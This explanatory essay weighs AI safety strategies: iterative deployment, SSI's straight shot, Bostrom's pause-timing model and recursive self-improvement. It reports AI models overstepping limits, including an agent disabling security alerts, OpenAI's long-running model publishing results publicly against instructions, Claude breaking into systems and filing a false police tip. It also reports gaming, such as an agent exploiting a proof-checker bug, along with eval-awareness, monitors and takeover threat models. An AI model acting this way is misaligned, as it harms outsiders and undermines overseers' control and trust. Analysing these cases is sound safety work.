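But faults can go unnoticed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. It also describes a failure that makes others harder to see, in which an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them.

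Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and false explanations moving them in opposite directions.

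This is mildly reassuring, because a common fear is that models behave better when they are being tested. OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, though less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests people designed.

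### The first attempt that has to succeed

People have so far survived the failures of AI systems and corrected many of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this cannot go on indefinitely. At some level of capability, an AI system could take control of the world if its goals led it to. All experience before that point comes from systems that could not have done so. A weaker system that tries to take over and fails would provide useful information, but its behaviour is an unreliable guide to what a system will do when it can succeed. The first system capable of taking control must therefore have acceptable goals from the start, because otherwise nobody will be able to correct it.

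This argument does not require a sudden jump, because developers could approach the threshold over decades and still have no experience with systems beyond it.

Critics who expect gradual progress deny that there will be any such decisive system. They expect waves of AI systems to take on more and more responsibility, with each system only a little stronger than those already in use. By analogy, if genetic enhancement kept improving, enhanced people would eventually surpass everyone else at everything, but there would be no single moment when scientists created "the superhuman". The critics can also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically towards users in 2023. Developers were able to correct it and avoid the same problem in later models.

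The critics' reply is a stronger argument against a single decisive moment than against the danger. If AI systems gradually take over running companies and public services, people could lose the ability to reverse course and not notice when it happened. Mistakes also become harder to correct as more of the economy depends on the systems, and having AI systems check one another helps only if enough of them are trustworthy.

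Spreading the risk over many releases doesn't remove it. If each of 50 releases had an independent 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 61%. Supporters of the iterative path expect lessons from each release to reduce the risk of the next. Growing capability increases that risk, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Some people may accept that one attempt will be critical and still expect it to go well, because earlier AI systems may have done much of the necessary safety research by then. OpenAI relies partly on this. It believes more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, meaning make it pursue the goals people intend, but admits this is unproven. The MIRI researcher objects that an AI strong enough to solve that problem may also be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. No one knows how far apart these two levels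 of capability are, or whether they differ at all. OpenAI's plan works only if there is a gap between them and the company can tell when its AI has reached that gap.

### Carrying lessons forward

Some lessons from one release don't carry over to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, even without a change of paradigm. Newer models may easily detect that a test environment is artificial when earlier models did not. The MIRI researcher recalls that in 2023 OpenAI announced that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people supervising the AI and people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

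Besides fixes for individual faults, developers carry forward their monitoring software, their collection of past failures to test against, and staff who have handled an incident. Knowing how to look for faults should stay useful for longer than the fix for any one fault. This advantage shrinks as models get better at concealing what they do, because the search methods then need replacing too.

Even a lasting lesson is useless if the developer ignores it, and there is reason to suspect that OpenAI might. Half a dozen people familiar with the company's long-term safety team told Fortune in 2024 that it never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left that year and complained that safety had come second to new products. Nolan also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who called OpenAI's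 approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

Companies have selfish reasons to correct their systems, since embarrassing failures drive away customers and attract regulators. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework also sets criteria that a model must meet before deployment. But commercial pressure is strongest for faults that customers notice, and much weaker for those that only the developer can see and that would take months to fix.

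### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) tests several of these premises. It describes limited, monitored internal use of a general model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In use, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. On one task, its instructions were to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it published them on a public website. In another case, each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved.

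OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for a person to review. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the report.

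Detection worked here because few people had the model and OpenAI was watching them use it. But small steps have a weakness, which is that a model can be on trend in overall capability and still differ sharply from its predecessors in one trait. Here the trait was persistence, and OpenAI had designed its tests for models that gave up sooner.

It is harder to judge how well the correction worked. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same failures it replayed, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle failures nobody has seen yet. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that when a model improved on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI gave no figures for this, and outsiders can't check it.

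The failures were survivable, but one could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but only after other participants in the open contest had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked result was only a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. If it had been more dangerous, closing the submission would also have come too late.

None of this required customers. The case is good evidence for using a model carefully and in stages, but it leaves open whether developers need to sell a model to the public to learn from it.

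### The false tip in Philadelphia

Detection went less well for Anthropic in 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published on 9 October, reports that its Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests.

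The best-known case took place on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page had described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content without any intent to deceive. Police later found the tip in their records, flagged as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

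Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. Other incidents went unnoticed for longer:

| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system during a security test | January 2026 | After its first review in July | About six months or more |
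| Earliest incident in the July report | April 2026 | 23 July or soon after | At least 12 weeks |
| Sent the false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days |

Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests but missed a separate batch, so the January break-in came to light later, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. That review began five days after the false tip, but the tip came from a different kind of test and stayed hidden for two more months. A company that released a stronger model every two months would have passed such a fault on to the next model before discovering it.

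These incidents also make the distinction between testing and release less clear. None of them involved a customer, but a model with live internet access can affect strangers whether or not its developer has released it.

Anthropic corrected problems much faster than it detected them. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the July review began. It later built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After finding the false tip, it shut down the automated process responsible and cut off live internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It is also changing how it trains the models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

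Cutting tests off from the live internet protects outsiders now, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so Anthropic may miss failures that appear only on real websites. OpenAI had concluded in July that tests should resemble real use as closely as possible.

Anthropic's own diagnosis of the cybersecurity incidents is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the iterative path. In its September report, the company traced them to two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard signs that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in the reports it published with earlier models, but more serious cases followed.

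Outsiders now have a larger part in the process. Anthropic gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the cybersecurity incidents. After the October report, the White House told AI companies that they must notify the parties affected by such incidents and fix the causes, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The requirement makes fixes less dependent on a company's goodwill, but a company can only report the failures it has found.

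## Building in one go, starting early or pausing late

People who plan for AGI disagree about when time for safety work is most useful. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company founded in 2024, set out to do all of its safety work in the laboratory and release nothing until it had a superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 for starting early, to give the world more time to live with strong systems before much stronger ones arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours developing AGI quickly and then waiting before deploying it. All three plans require a developer to hold back in some way, which its rivals may not do.

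### SSI's straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned a straight shot, which means building the final system without selling intermediate products. Fortune (2024) quoted their promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

Sutskever gave his reasons in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that having products on the market forces a company into what he called a rat race, with difficult trade-offs, while a company with nothing to sell can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. He also thought the $3 billion SSI had raised would go further than outsiders assume. Its rivals had raised far more, but much of their compute goes to serving customers and much of their research effort goes to product features.

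Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that a large company spreads this over many projects, and that researchers don't need the biggest computers to test an idea. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. He agreed, though, that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tried it at larger and larger scale. A small laboratory may therefore find the right idea with little compute and still need far more to show that it works.

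Sutskever also gave reasons against the straight shot. He thinks most people, including most who work on AI, can't picture AI much stronger than what they see every day, and that reading about such a system has far less effect than watching it work. If the first powerful AI that people see is a superintelligence, they will have had no chance to prepare. He said he had come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might change SSI's plans. When asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he said "maybe". SSI might also drop the plan if the wait is long, and he expected the kind of system he has in mind to take 5 to 20 years.

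The straight shot he described is less abrupt than its name suggests, because SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually. He imagines a system that knows little at first but learns extremely fast, like a brilliant 15-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would therefore include a period of trial and error. This makes the plan more realistic, but it also makes testing before release less useful, since the tests could cover only what the system knew at the time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first system able to take control must already have acceptable goals, the trial and error might begin too late.

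Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI in 2026, bringing the total SSI has raised to $8 billion, according to Economist figures cited in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* The Israeli business newspaper Globes gives about the same figure for Nvidia's investment but a total of $7 billion.

On 26 August 2026, Globes reported that SSI would launch its first language model by early the following week. The claim came from Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI. Sutskever remained silent. No release can be confirmed as of early December 2026. In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch had given an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

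Globes also reported speculation that the model updates its own weights as it reads. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told the newspaper that constant learning might change a model's nature in unexpected ways. Sutskever's fast learner would face the same risk.

SSI avoids customers, but it still has investors, and some of them are reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Without revenue, he can ignore them only until he needs more money. If SSI started selling a language model, it would no longer be taking a straight shot in the strict sense.

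### Starting early to go slowly

In OpenAI's 2023 plan for AGI, chief executive Sam Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and whether the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors is fast or slow. He wrote that many at the company thought soon and slow was the safest combination. Late and slow would be safer still if people could simply choose it, but supporters of an early start think a late start makes slow progress less likely.

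The argument for pausing late depends on the claim that time is worth more once strong systems exist. Safety researchers can then experiment on systems close to the ones that matter, and use each generation to help check the next. Lawmakers tend to respond to problems they can see, and the public gets used to AI by living with it. A year at that stage could be worth several years of earlier preparation.

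Supporters also need a reason to think that waiting makes later progress more abrupt. One reason is that developers may find it harder to agree as their number grows. Another is overhang, a stock of unused resources that would let capability jump once a missing piece is found or a pause ends. Suppose the compute a leading developer can afford for one training run grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate of the past decade. Governments then ban any run larger than today's for two years, while factories keep making chips.

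| Largest training run (today = 1) | Today | After one year | After two years, when the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Two-year ban | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Developers can reach 16 times the starting level after two years with or without the ban. Without it, they take two fourfold steps and can study the system in between, while after a ban they can take a single sixteenfold step. They could still choose to climb slowly then, but each would worry that a rival would take the whole increase at once.

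The size of the jump depends on how the supply of chips changes. If the ban discouraged investment, so that affordable compute only doubled each year, the first run after the ban would use four times as much compute as today's. This would be an ordinary step, taken a year later than without the ban.

Even a pause that builds up an overhang can gain time overall. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from hardware and half from algorithms, and that a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated hardware to make up three months of progress immediately, so AGI arrives three months later than it would have. The pause therefore adds six months with today's systems and removes three with stronger ones, which is worthwhile unless a month with the stronger systems is worth more than two months now. The case for starting early depends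 on this relative value, which nobody has measured.

The main objection is that acting early also increases the supply of chips and the number of competitors. Investors pay for chips because AI companies keep producing impressive systems, so a company that hurries to use up today's overhang helps to finance the next one. The overhang argument leaves this out because it assumes that the supply of chips grows on its own. Success also attracts competitors. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Most of them are far from the frontier, so the leading group may still be small enough to reach an agreement. But SSI's founder came from OpenAI, whose early progress did not keep the number of developers down.

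A developer can also do more to bring AGI forward than to slow progress after it, because the speed of that progress depends largely on the technology. If progress turns out to be fast anyway, starting early will have reduced the time to prepare by years without any benefit.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares launching a superintelligence to performing risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

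His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

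Choosing a date is harder, because safety work can lower the risk while people wait. The basic timing model has four variables:

- m0, the yearly death rate before AGI, which is 1 in 40;
- m1, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1 in 1,400;
- the risk that a launch today would kill everyone;
- the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year in the model, and an immediate launch would have given them an 80% chance of a very long life, so the wait also costs about 2 percentage points. With gain and loss so close, only a short delay is worthwhile. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

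(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

where k is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The result is 18.6%, which takes 8.1 months to reach. The waits for several other cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are much longer:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
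| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting reduces the risk so little. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%.

In a fuller version, Bostrom separates the time until AGI exists from a pause before it is widely deployed. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that.

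If the risk today is 20%, the best pause in this scenario is 9.4 months, and the risk at launch is about 9.4%. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 10.5%. They would launch about four and a half years sooner, with roughly one percentage point more risk. This is why Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment.

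The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, and recent evidence for one is mixed. OpenAI found faults in its long-running model that its tests had missed, and it built safeguards against them once it could study the model. At Anthropic, however, two faults kept recurring in more serious forms even though the company had access to the real systems all along.

Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know the starting risk but can run tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delays the launch by about a year and a half. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

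Bostrom's analysis counts only the interests of people now alive. He leaves future generations for later work and says that the results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. This restriction greatly affects the best length of wait. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs the risk of the launch against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If the second risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait in the 20% case under a model of that kind is about 29 years instead of 8.1 months.

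The death rate in the basic model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first years. If the death rate stayed at its actual present level, the best wait in the 20% case would be about 11 years. Because today's population would age and die faster during that time, the best wait would be somewhat shorter, but still years rather than months.

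The results are just as sensitive to values, so people who accept all of Bostrom's facts could still reach very different launch dates. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If each later year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29.1 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and with a mild aversion to gambling with one's life, the best wait is 4.4 years.

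Bostrom is partly responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and think disaster is almost certain without one. They disagree with him largely about the model's inputs. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, even the basic version of the model gives a wait of 35.5 years.

### Holding back while rivals advance

In 2023, Anthropic committed in its published safety policy to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the commitments to pause that it would have had to keep regardless of what its rivals did.

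If one developer pauses alone for the 9.4 months in Bostrom's scenario while the best score on Epoch AI's capability index keeps rising by 14 points a year, its rivals gain about 11 points. The developer could conclude that pausing would lose it the lead without making the world any safer, since a less careful rival would deploy first.

Competition pushes developers to start early and hurry towards AGI, so they need restraint only for the slow part of these plans, whether that means small steps or a pause before deployment. A company can therefore accept the argument for starting early, or Bostrom's, and carry out only the half that suits it commercially. SSI, by contrast, can wait relatively easily while it has nothing to sell, but waiting will be much harder once it has a working system or a rival is about to finish first.

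Sutskever predicted in 2025 that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful. Their leaders' statements have moved in that direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Sam Altman tells Fortune OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also petitioned the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

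Altman added that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade is unacceptable, according to Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety, says OpenAI CEO* (2026). By that standard, even Bostrom's pause may be too short, since the risk when it ends is 9% to 10% in the five-year scenario.

Companies sometimes stop when something has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI shut down parts of the training of its Astra model after a safety incident and released the model some weeks later, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that in the autumn OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures and offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by early December. These decisions show that a company can hold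 back a faulty product despite competition. Bostrom's pause would be harder, because a developer might have to hold back a system with no known fault for most of a year.

Some staff doubt that their employers would pause. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays an Axios report of debates inside both companies about whether to release their newest models or keep them for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Keeping a model inside the company is only a partial pause, since the developer can still use it for research and build a stronger one before the public has seen the first.

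Bostrom lists many ways a pause can go wrong. If it comes too early, people may refuse another one later, when it would help more. Work may move to secret programmes, the military or less careful countries. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving and create an overhang, which could also happen during his own late pause. At fourfold growth a year, the compute available for a training run would roughly triple in 9.4 months. That is less than a full year's growth, so a short pause has a clear advantage over a long one in this respect.

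A limit on every leading developer would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. In 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability may grow each year. The idea has come up again recently. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has said what he thinks legislation should contain and described steps Anthropic has taken on its own, while OpenAI has proposed its models' perplexity as a measure that could help pace development. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because OpenAI's first reasoning models became much more capable while their perplexity hardly changed.

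## AI that speeds up AI research

When AI systems help build their successors, the pace of research depends partly on the AI, whereas plans for an early start or a late pause assume that people set it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this process, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. Its extreme form is an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months.

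The loop resembles iteration in that both lead from one system to a better one, but in the loop the system does some of the research, for instance by writing the code that trains its successor. In iteration, people learn from the system, as when OpenAI's staff watched their long-running model get around restrictions, then built new tests and retrained it. A working loop also changes the pace of progress, which can stay steady for decades when a company only iterates. The loop doesn't require customers, either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased internal models.

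### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms and compare each to a process in human evolution.

The first mechanism works through changes to an AI's code and design, which play the role that genes play in humans. An AI system proposes a change to a network's structure, its training procedure or the chips it runs on. Researchers or an automatic test measure the result, and the next system includes the change if it helps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program in which language models propose and refine algorithms, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. Developers can edit an AI's code in seconds, while people can't rewrite their own genes at will, so this mechanism could matter far more for AI than it has for humans.

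The second works through data, as culture does. An AI uses compute to produce something reusable, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution, and later systems build on it. AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level this way, with no change to its basic design. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search explored them and found better ones. The network then trained on the results, so the next search began with better suggestions.

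The third mechanism is specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also growing his own food, even with every physics book available. If specialised AI agents do a job with fewer resources, they can use what they save to run more agents, which can specialise further. Today's groups of agents mostly save time by working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will ever contribute much.

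None of the three mechanisms requires an AI to work alone. Programs that tune training settings or search for better network designs have been part of AI research for years. The data mechanism has the clearest precedent, AlphaZero, but the rules of a game determine who won, an advantage that researchers lack.

### A growth law with one unknown exponent

A simple equation describes the loop:

dA/dt = c·A^p

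Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent p measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. When A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1, and 2.8 if p is 1.5. With c = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the three cases develop as follows:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
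| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

If p is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling is shorter than the last. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

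No real system becomes infinitely capable. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the researchers who applied this kind of law to AI treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. The date of that point is very sensitive to p. With c = 1, it comes after 1/(p − 1) years, which is two years for p = 1.5 and ten years for p = 1.1.

The same paper gives a version of the law from growth economics that shows what p is made of:

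dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much adding labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. If λ is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. Once AI does all the research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Combining the exponents gives p = 1 + λ − β. An explosion therefore requires λ to exceed β, so that the additional researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

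Researchers can try to work this out from history. Epoch AI explains that returns to research are strong enough for an explosion if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. The result depends on what counts as effort. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate used earlier for effective compute, and research effort doubles each year, p is above 1. But if the effort that matters is compute for experiments, and it grows fourfold a year, p is below 1. With the newer estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress, p is above 1 again. The answer therefore depends on figures that specialists disagree about by a factor of two.

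Past growth may also be a poor guide to the loop, because companies added researchers and chips together, while a loop could add a million AI researchers to nearly the same stock of chips. Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion, since many copies working at once can't always replace one researcher who works for longer. Some steps can't start until earlier ones finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several measurements that economists still need, including the returns to research when growth is no longer steady. It leaves modelling research taste, the sense for which ideas are worth pursuing, to future work.

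The value of p also depends on the unit of A, so a claim about p means little without a definition of capability. For the same models, a steady rise on Epoch AI's capability index means p = 0 if A is the index score, while a steady doubling of METR's time horizon means p = 1 if A is the horizon.

### What slows the loop

The equation assumes that everything research needs grows along with capability. But an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a training run to finish, and building a better chip takes a factory that takes years to construct. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to turn the hyperbolic curve into an S-shape well before it nears infinity, though nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

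Growth can be very fast even if a bottleneck keeps capability from becoming infinite. In the p = 1.5 case, capability reaches 4 after a year and is then rising at 8 units a year. If experiments keep it from rising any faster after that, capability reaches 12 after two years, compared with 7.4 under ordinary exponential growth.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. If AI makes 80% of research work a hundred times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, research becomes just under five times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would be only five times faster. But the slow share can shrink, and if AI takes over half of it, the limit rises to ten times.

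*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an economic model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps the others, as when better chips speed up software research, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which can happen even if software research alone would not produce explosive growth. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point of infinite growth, within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

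The six years are of limited use as a forecast, because the simulation assumes that AI has already fully automated software research and depends on exponents that are hard to measure. The finding that p for software alone isn't decisive is more robust. A sceptic who shows that software research has diminishing returns must also show that money and better hardware won't make up for them.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case against an intelligence explosion in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to accelerate for a long time, an extraordinary claim for which its supporters have given too little evidence. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, one step that is hard to speed up can hold back all the others, and physical resources are limited. Exponential growth in computing power has also often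 produced only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad's point about ideas has good historical support. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that training people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This reply works for the thinking involved in research but not for experiments, which would compete for the same chips. His demand for evidence is also hard to dismiss, because an acceleration that lasts a year or two is compatible with both an explosion and the lower part of an S-curve.

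Judging results may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. A loop needs a way to tell whether each change is an improvement, and if its test is faulty, it will get better at exploiting the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

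### Writing code, leading tasks

AI's contribution to AI research is easiest to measure as its share of the code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. But developers fully delegated only 11.9% of proposed changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the rest still needed a person's contribution. Code can count as mostly AI-written even if an engineer told the model what to write, rejected two versions and corrected the third.

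More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated from this that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled. His calculation assumes that code is no wordier than before and that each line is just as useful, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

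Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tried to measure whole tasks instead. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI leads, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

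IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by taking about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method.

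The jump from 1% to 26% in six months probably makes the change in Claude's abilities look more abrupt than it was. A task counts only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so steady improvement across many similar tasks can push many of them over that threshold at about the same time. This is also a reason not to extrapolate the trend to 100%, since the remaining tasks may be the ones where supervision is hardest to give up.

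### Finding new methods

AI does best at research tasks with an automatic score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Deciding what to investigate is much harder than reproducing a result, but there are signs of progress there too. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

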